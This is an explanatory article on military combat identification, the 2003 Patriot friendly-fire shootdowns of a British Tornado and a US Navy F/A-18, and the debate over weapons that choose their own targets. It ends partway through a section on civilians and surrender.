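# Combat identification and the debate over autonomous targeting

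## How do armed forces tell friend, foe and civilian apart?

Combat identification is the military task of deciding whether a detected object or person is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, with enough confidence to act. Armed forces may have to identify a mark on a radar screen, a vehicle in a thermal sight or a man at the end of a street. They use radio signals, sensors, flight rules, shared maps and their own eyes, but they still make mistakes. Writers on military technology, among them the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, cite these mistakes as evidence in the dispute over autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets.

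The mistake that gets most attention is fratricide, or friendly fire, which is an attack on one's own or allied forces. *Combat Identification* (2002), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, cited American research that attributed 10 to 15 per cent of friendly casualties in past operations to fratricide. In March 2026 Kuwaiti defenders mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian air attack, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. The first accounts suggested that ground-based defences were responsible. Later reports, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggested that it was a Kuwaiti fighter, without official confirmation.

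### Two errors

Misidentification can lead a force to fire on a friend (fratricide) or a civilian, or to fail to act against an enemy.

The attack on Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, is an example of the missed enemy. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a heavily redacted copy of the Army's investigation, reported that an unknown object appeared on radar about four minutes before the explosion, while the watch team and its camera were following an American drone in to land. Investigators blamed the team's failure to "interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The soldiers recalled two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. So the American drone was probably a distraction, and the crew did not mistake the attacker for it. The day after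 the attack, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) had quoted unnamed officials who thought the base might have confused the two. The base had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones, so the main missed opportunity was to order everyone to take cover.

A stricter test for "hostile" reduces fratricide but lets more enemies through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile battery gives every aircraft a score for how hostile it looks. Friends average 0 and enemies average 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the battery fires at everything above 1, it fires on 16 per cent of the friends and lets 16 per cent of the enemies through. If the threshold is raised to 2, it fires on only 2 per cent of the friends but lets half the enemies through. Because the groups overlap, moving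 the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better evidence can reduce both. If improved sensors raised the enemy average to 3, a battery with a threshold of 2 would still fire on 2 per cent of the friends but would let only 16 per cent of the enemies through.

A strict identification test limited British air defenders in Kosovo in 1999. Their High Velocity Missile and Javelin units could not identify aircraft reliably, so commanders placed them on "weapons hold", which meant that they could fire only in self-defence. The National Audit Office reported that the Ministry of Defence expected Rapier, another British anti-aircraft missile, to work at 25 per cent of its full capability under similar limits. But a commander who faces a mass missile raid may reasonably accept weaker proof, because a single missile that gets through could do more harm than a mistaken shot.

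*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports a Canadian experiment that measured both how often people shot friendly soldiers and how often they failed to shoot enemies. The 24 volunteers, recruited from the researchers' own defence laboratory and local universities, played a computer game set at a checkpoint. Friendly and enemy soldiers walked past one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, judging by uniform, weapon, gait and whether the rifle was aimed. In some runs they also had either a rifle-mounted device that lit up for a friend or a handheld map of friendly positions. With either aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends. However, the volunteers faced no real danger, and the game included no civilians.

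### The radio password

The rifle device imitated a system that aircraft have carried for decades. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, works like a sentry's password. Before a mission, matching codes are loaded into the aircraft and the air-defence unit's equipment. When the unit's radar detects an aircraft, it opens a track, which is the system's record of one moving object and the label assigned to it. An interrogator near the radar then transmits a coded challenge. A transponder on the aircraft checks that the challenge is valid and sends back a coded reply. The interrogator checks the code and uses the reply's direction and timing to match it to a track. If the code is correct and the reply matches the track, the operator's display shows that track as a friend.

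Several kinds of exchange, or modes, can run in parallel. Mode 1 is unencrypted. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Mode 4 was the encrypted military mode at the time of the 2003 Iraq war. Encryption matters because an enemy who can copy a friendly reply can pass as friendly.

Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has new encryption and a new signal. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes two further changes. Transponders wait a short random time before they answer, so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. A shooter can also send a "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which a Mode 5 transponder answers even when its crew has left it in standby.

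Getting this to work across the services took time. In a large joint test off the US East Coast in 2013, many aircraft and radars exchanged Mode 5 signals successfully, but the two big missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join at the start because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. DOT&E noted that the Navy had since corrected the manuals and that the services planned software fixes for the other problems.

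Mode 5 is now standard equipment in NATO. The alliance set a deadline for replacing Mode 4, according to Armada International's *À La Mode*. NATO policy lets each member certify its own equipment, and Italy's military airworthiness directorate has adopted this arrangement (DAAA, 2025). Britain spent £260 million to fit Mode 5 to more than 400 platforms, covering 31 types of aircraft, ship, vehicle and radar, according to *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, an article from its defence procurement agency, DE&S. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports that American production has passed 10,000 transponders. By June 2025 the US Navy was paying for a $30 million refresh of its common transponder, BAE Systems (2025) announced. These figures count sets ordered or built and do not show how many work at any given time.

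### What silence means

In every version of IFF, a correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is not strong evidence of anything. A silent aircraft may be hostile, or it may be a friend with a broken transponder, like the British Tornado in 2003 whose set had probably lost power without warning the crew. One side may lack the right code, as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes for Mode 1. Terrain may block the signal. The aircraft may also be civilian, since airliners carry transponders for air traffic control but hold no military key. Mode 5 helps when someone has left the transponder in standby, but not when it has no power.

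When an aircraft doesn't answer an identification signal, the chance that it is hostile depends on how many of the aircraft flying are hostile. Suppose 99 of 100 aircraft are friendly and 2 per cent of friendly aircraft have a dead transponder. About two friends and one enemy will fail to answer, so a silent aircraft is more likely to be a friend. With fifty aircraft on each side, the same failure rate gives one silent friend and fifty silent enemies, although the operator sees the same blank response as before.

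A display should therefore distinguish "no reply" from "enemy". The American Battlefield Combat Identification System, an IFF set for ground vehicles, made this distinction. When a gunner used the laser rangefinder, the system sent an encrypted query to the target vehicle, and a friendly reply lit a lamp in the gunsight, all in under a second. According to Bryant and Smith, if no reply came, the gunner heard a recorded message that the target was "unknown".

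### Other evidence, and how it fails

When an aircraft does not reply to an identification signal, operators have to rely on other evidence. The easiest to obtain is its flight profile, since radar already measures speed, height and course. The profile rules out many possibilities, but it only shows what an object is doing at that moment, and a fast jet descending towards a radar can look for a while like a missile aimed at it.

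A target's signature, such as the pattern of its radar echo or its outline in a sight, can reveal the type of aircraft or vehicle, but the type does not establish which side it belongs to. After Poland joined NATO, its army still had air-defence equipment from its Warsaw Pact days, and the National Audit Office warned that without agreed procedures other NATO forces would take it for a threat and attack it. Small drones have made this problem worse because opposing forces fly similar or even identical models, many of which carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Thermal sights are good at detecting objects but often can't show clearly what they are.

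Flight rules can replace identification signals. Planners set corridors, heights and speeds for returning aircraft, and defenders assume that any aircraft keeping to them is friendly. An enemy may find and use the corridor, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to stay inside it. Even full compliance protects an aircrew only if the route planners and missile crews have communicated with each other. The Tornado crew shot down in 2003 had kept to the published heights and speeds.

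Data links let units share their tracks, so a battery that cannot identify an aircraft can get the identification from one that can. This requires all units to be on the network and use compatible messages, and neither is guaranteed. In the 2013 test, some command systems could identify an aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, the main NATO data link, because they had implemented different versions of the message standard. Secrecy also limits sharing. When Britain lent an older link to a Finnish warship, it had to send an officer to operate it.

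Old information may be worse than none, because people trust it. In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith delayed the handheld map of friendly positions by 10 seconds. Their volunteers hit enemies at about the same rate but shot significantly more friends, whether or not they had been told about the delay. The researchers noted that real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes.

When other methods fail, troops have to identify targets by sight. Modern weapons often reach further than anyone can see clearly, and night fighting adds fatigue. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition vehicles carried fluorescent orange panels so that pilots could recognise them, but dust and smoke often hid the panels. American A-10 pilots destroyed two British Warrior armoured vehicles in that war, killing nine soldiers. Even in exercises on home ground, the British army found in a 1995 analysis that 12 per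 cent of all engagements would have involved fratricide.

### People on the ground

Nearly all of this equipment identifies only friendly forces. On the ground, troops often need to distinguish civilians from enemy fighters instead, or as well. Civilians don't carry military transponders or appear on maps of friendly forces. Both their enemies and their protectors may be unfamiliar with the area, and some fighters don't wear uniforms.

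Under the law of war's duty of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender or are incapacitated by wounds gain protection, provided that they do not fight on or try to escape. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is.

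Whether a person is a lawful target can change while a sensor is tracking him. A soldier running with a rifle is a lawful target, but he stops being one if a minute later he is on the ground with a stomach wound, unable to fight. His uniform and location are the same, so someone has to notice the wound and understand what it means. Similarly, if a soldier raises his hands, someone has to see this and judge whether the surrender is real.

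Distinction is separate from proportionality, the rule that weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A force can identify its target correctly and still break the proportionality rule by doing too much harm to the people around it. NATO (2016) tells its forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise this incidental harm. The United States objected to the doctrine's wording on this point, arguing that the duty comes from proportionality.

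### Who decides to fire

Once identification has produced a label, such as friend, foe or civilian, a person or a machine has to act on it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) classifies these arrangements by what a person can still do once the machine is running.

The radar of a missile battery guarding an airfield might detect a fast object that does not answer IFF, and the battery's computer might then label it hostile. A semi-autonomous battery, with a human in the loop, would launch only after an operator approved that target. A supervised autonomous battery, with a human on the loop, would select the target and launch by itself unless the operator stepped in, and the operator might have only a few seconds to do so. A fully autonomous battery, with the human out of the loop, would select the target and launch with nobody able to intervene in time.

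The radar, the computer and the label are the same in all three cases, and so is any mistake in the label. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's sophistication as separate from how much control a person keeps over it. A landmine is among the simplest weapons, yet no human is in the loop once someone has armed it. In 2015, they counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode, for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to. They found that weapons that select and engage targets entirely on their own were rare.

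## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is the US Army's main air- and missile-defence system. A battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where soldiers watch the radar tracks. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. Crews can run a battery in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop, where the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

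John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a contractor's engineer explaining that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered, and early studies found its automatic logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

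In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. The Army was convinced afterward that the mode worked, although a congressional investigation later credited Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but by his own account it had no effect.

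In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but it had no general air-defence role. Defense Science Board (2005), the summary of an inquiry by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes these limits. Both crews that killed friendly airmen thought they were shooting at a missile.

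### The Tornado, 22 March

The British Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot interceptor hit it at 23:48 UTC on 22 March, early on the 23rd in Kuwait. The impact killed both crew instantly.

A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at the battery. The British board of inquiry, as summarised by the Ministry of Defence, traced that symbol to the computer's classification rules. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had used very broad criteria, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The board thought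 the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but it got no answer. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a failed IFF set because they didn't know theirs had failed.

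All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, so the board counted the battery's missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have mattered less than this finding implies, because an IFF set without power may not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery probably lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon acted alone. The crew launched the missile, and according to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, with an operator approving the shot. The board considered that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would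 have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire. The board criticised those rules as too weak to stop a crew from shooting down a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.

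The board named eight contributory factors. The five concerning Patriot were its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF set, misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, and airspace planning that did not account for where Patriot missiles could reach.

US Central Command found that a failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also accepted that the crew had complied with the rules. The two accounts differ on what else went wrong, and the British one is more convincing because a silent transponder alone does not make Patriot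 display an aircraft as a missile. The Tornado also had to match a missile's flight profile, and it did so because the profile was so broadly defined.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second check of each target before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which blocked firing, but left the computers in automatic mode. As a result, a battery would fire at any track it had classified as a threat as soon as someone returned a launcher to ready.

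On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18C near Karbala, in central Iraq, back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot in the moment, so the order caused them to fire.

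The battery launched two PAC-3 interceptors. A PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own seeker for the final approach. According to Hawley, the seekers had no ballistic missile to find and locked on to the nearby F/A-18. White's father said that his son saw the launches and tried to evade but had less than ten seconds.

The official US investigation reached a different conclusion about the first part. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a summary released by Central Command that December found that the operators had mistaken White's jet itself for an Iraqi missile. One battery reported a missile, and the command centre designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and judged that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made everyone else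 more confident. The summary did not explain how the operators could mistake a jet for a missile, which is much faster.

The two accounts of the launch order are close. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as finding that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that the soldiers violated procedures for obtaining that status. The Post described this as an order to launch two missiles, but Hawley's account depends on the difference between an order to go to launch status and an order to fire.

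Hawley has given two accounts of the incident, one involving a phantom missile and the other only a misidentified jet. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that Patriot had misclassified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is Central Command's version.

In *Blue On Blue*, Robert Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter embedded with the battalion, describes seeing displays in Kuwait before the war that showed missiles where there was nothing and, less often, labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody passed the warning on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in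 Kuwait.

Riggs had left the battery by 2 April, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources, who said the track looked more credible than any earlier false one. Several batteries were tracking the object, which appeared to have been launched from Iraq and to be heading for Riggs's former battery. Pressing one more button would have shown whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery launched its interceptors before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the track of the second F/A-18 in White's pair change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Its officers had more time. They held fire despite orders to launch and checked the flight data, and the pilot survived.

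Both versions of the F/A-18 loss would be partly right if the missile was a false target that White's jet helped to create. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that their computers had matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of software and military accidents, similarly describes "ghost tracks" that arose when neighbouring radars followed the same aircraft. Postol also said that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft they hit, which fits a launch at a false position better than one at the jet's true position.

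That is still an inference. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and Scharre wrote in 2016 that nobody knew why the interceptor had tracked onto the F/A-18.

The accounts also seem to differ on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if the Army never issued the reprimand.

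### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

About two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site and fired a missile at it, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents. The Pentagon has published only a summary of the board's report, and the full version is classified. In the summary, the board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identifies three shortfalls.

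The board was not surprised that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", since training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A 2003 Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, gives one reason for the poor results. In earlier tests, so many units had challenged the same aircraft that the transponders became overloaded, which could stop a friendly aircraft from replying.

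The next shortfall was situational awareness. Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not build a common picture because they lacked the necessary communication links and a way to match one another's tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and even its link to its own battalion was sometimes weak.

The board also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The system ran largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust it. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while many coalition aircraft were flying.

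The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting air-defence systems better and giving operators more control over major decisions. Hawley quotes two unclassified extracts from the full report that go a little further. One says Patriot should move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and the other says crews should train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

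The same board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight intercepts, and the board considered the ninth probable. Iraqi ballistic missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces. Central Command told Arms Control Today that the batteries had let six more missiles go because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, so they were not the hardest possible test. Still, Patriot had the automation that made the F/A-18 loss possible because people cannot run a ballistic-missile engagement step by step, and Hawley agrees that they cannot.

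### One in 20,000, or two in eleven

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot batteries shot down two of them, or roughly 1 in 20,000. But US Patriot units fired at only eleven targets, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. Hawley calls that rate unacceptable.

Both figures are correct. The smaller is roughly a pilot's chance of being shot down on a given flight, and the larger is the chance that a target a crew is about to fire on is friendly. The gap is wide because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on those flights made friendly aircraft a noticeable share of the targets.

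If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine and the error rate had stayed the same, Patriot would have engaged about 902 targets, of which two, or 0.2 per cent, would have been friendly aircraft. With only nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, some 22 times better than its actual rate, to keep friendly aircraft to 1 per cent of its targets. A system tuned for a mass raid can therefore seem too dangerous to friendly aircraft in a war with few missiles, even with the same software.

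The figure of 1 in 20,000 understates the risk to sorties that passed within range of a Patriot, because not every sortie did. But many batteries could observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions, so the error rate per observation was more like one in a million or lower. Because only two friendly aircraft were shot down, the true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

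The figure of two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements also combines two kinds of mistake. Hawley's 2017 paper describes all eleven as ballistic-missile engagements, but the Tornado was labelled an "anti-radiation missile". It was the only time a US battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and it killed a British crew. The other ten were ballistic-missile engagements, one of which shot down a friendly aircraft. Ding gives a higher total of three incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 per cent, but that appears to include the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.

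### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first responded by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for permission, so this restriction more or less removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied.

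Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, the battery cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. The Army also added oversight to the decisions before a launch and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

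To change how crews learned, Hawley's team ran a demonstration course with an operational unit, using expert instructors and deliberate practice on difficult cases. The results were good. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, in both the system and its training. Hawley, who had spent years working on those corrections, was less satisfied in 2017. Training was not substantially longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at managing an air battle. In operational tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and the crew faced a situation it had not trained for.

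## Do such failures count against letting weapons choose their own targets?

Scharre helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous systems between 2008 and 2013. In 2016 he used the Patriot shootdowns to argue that weapons that choose their own targets are riskier than weapons that wait for a person's approval. His argument is purely about safety, specifically how much harm a weapon does when it fails. He assumes that the weapon can usually attack lawfully, which he thinks is already realistic in a few settings, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians.

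### Failures that repeat

The argument starts from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", which are failures in complex systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and whose faults spread too fast for anyone to step in. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, and the operators needed more than two hours to discover the stuck valve. Each fault was small, but engineers cannot foresee every combination of small faults, and over enough years of use one they missed will occur.

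Software adds faults of its own. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the better rate it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may never matter, but when eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a situation no test had covered. In war, an enemy is also looking for such errors and may hack a weapon, feed it false signals or exploit its predictable behaviour.

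Identical weapons run the same software and so share the same flaws. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

The last premise concerns how long a failure can continue. Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the aircrew has picked. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours and dive on a radar that no person selected. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a friendly radar, though it could hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each attack by radio, the mistakes would stop once that person noticed them.

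Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten identical batteries share a fault, each fires two wrong shots a minute, and nobody can stop them for five minutes. They would fire 100 wrong shots. If each battery held only eight missiles, the batteries would run out after four minutes, having fired 80. If a person had to approve every launch, and each crew made one mistake before realising that something was wrong, the total would be ten.

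Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In this example, it would have to fail less than a tenth as often to do less damage on average. Even then, 100 wrong shots in five minutes could start a war or lose a battle, while ten mistakes spread over a campaign probably would not. But the comparison assumes the crews notice the fault. If they approve whatever the computer recommends, they will also fire 100 wrong shots.

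### Did people limit the damage in 2003?

People had authority over both batteries in 2003. An operator approved the shot at the Tornado, and an officer's order set off the launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot. Scharre admits that human involvement prevented neither loss, but he thinks it kept the losses from turning into mass fratricide, because operators could halt the system once it was clearly failing.

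There is little evidence that people stopped a run of mistakes. In Hawley's account, the standby workaround that commanders adopted after the Tornado loss helped to cause the next loss. The small number of losses is not proof that people intervened successfully, since the fault may not have recurred while a battery was ready to fire.

The second F/A-18 in the pair would be a better example for Scharre, though he does not use it. He thought the cause of the first jet's loss was so rare that it probably would not have happened again. But by Riggs's account, another Patriot system labelled the second jet a ballistic missile that same night, and its officers held fire. If Riggs's unnamed sources were right, two batteries made the same error within a short time, and people stopped one of them from firing. This is what Scharre's argument predicts, although the evidence comes from one account.

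A supporter of autonomy could still reply that the Patriot case is mainly evidence against nominal human supervision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time, little outside information and training that encouraged them to trust the computer. In automatic mode, the battery would have shot down the aircraft too. The case is therefore a reason to prefer a human in the loop only if that human has the time, information and skill to disagree with the machine.

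### People who watch machines

Hawley's work on Patriot explains why such supervision is hard. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley, who calls them "incidents waiting to happen". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Their attention drifts, and they get little practice at the decisions they are supposed to take over when it goes wrong.

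Patriot's design added to the problem because its automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing. It gave operators few points at which to influence the computer's decisions while still leaving it the tasks that required speed. Hawley also faults the Army for treating supervision as a lighter version of manual control, when it is a different job that needs its own training.

An Army crew that has not learned this job may have the authority to refuse a shot but never use it. Then, in Hawley's words, quoted by Scharre, "control responsibility is ceded to the machine", and a nominally semi-autonomous system becomes automatic in practice. Hawley therefore wants crews trained much better, but he still considers automation necessary against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. He says he has become less optimistic about using such systems safely, and that the technology may be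 the easiest part to fix.

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) contrasts Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system. Aegis can also fire automatically, but its crews have more control over what it does. They write rules, called doctrine, for which threats the computer may engage and under what conditions. They can also choose among several levels of automation and block launches with a physical switch. Scharre describes a culture in which Aegis sailors treat the automation as a way to carry out decisions the captain has already made, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to rely on it for answers.

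The comparison suggests that good organisation can make a highly automated weapon safer. It doesn't prove this, because the two systems do different jobs and because the cruiser Vincennes was using Aegis when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Scharre also thinks the comparison does little to support full autonomy, because Aegis's safety depends on people who keep watching and adjusting the system, which nobody could do for a weapon out of contact.

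### Teams, and a ban

Scharre prefers to combine people and machines. He separates three jobs a person may do: operating the weapon, judging whether an attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. A machine may take over the first without taking over the others. His example is C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at American bases. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits, but an operator still checks each target before the system fires.

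He also describes an F-15E crew steering a weapon towards a suspected radar during the 1999 Kosovo war. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A weapon sent to fixed coordinates with no person watching would have hit the building.

Teaming people with computers helps less when time is short, as Scharre himself points out in a footnote on chess. For some years such teams beat computers alone, but when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the person added nothing and could do harm. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about that long to decide. So the case for teams is strongest in attacks like the one in Kosovo, where the crew could abandon the shot without losing much, and weakest in missile defence, where hesitation can be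 fatal.

Scharre still does not support a total ban. In *Army of None* he doubts that states would agree to one and keep to it. He sees more promise in narrower measures, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or a shared principle about the role of human judgment in war.

### Could better software development prevent it?

In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the Patriot losses to decisions made years earlier, when the military ordered and built the software. If developers fix the requirements early and then hear little from the people who will use the system, dangerous flaws can survive until combat. Perrow's theory instead emphasizes the system's complexity, and much of the debate about Patriot concerns what its crews did in the last minute. Ding applies his explanation to other accidents, including the Vincennes shootdown.

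Before the invasion, people in the Army knew about Patriot's brittle automatic logic, its unreliable IFF and the false missile tracks that soldiers had seen in Kuwait, but nobody had fixed these problems. That weakens Patriot as an example of a normal accident, because Perrow's theory is about combinations of failures that nobody could have foreseen.

Better development would answer part of Scharre's argument by making failures rarer, perhaps much rarer. If a failure did occur, though, ten identical batteries would still share it and, in the invented example, fire 100 wrong shots in five minutes. Reducing that number takes other measures, such as smaller magazines, a limited area of operation or a reliable way to stop the weapon.

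Ding's remedy also depends on operators noticing when the system does something strange and reporting it to developers, as the soldiers in Kuwait could have done. A weapon that operates out of contact would produce fewer such reports. An army that left known faults in Patriot for years might do the same with an autonomous weapon. Ding gives good reason to think that the 2003 losses were avoidable, but does not show that a military would avoid future losses.

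### Civilians, the wounded and surrender

Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually start by asking whether a machine can tell who is a lawful target, a question Scharre sets aside. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person might understand the scene at once, but a machine might register two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

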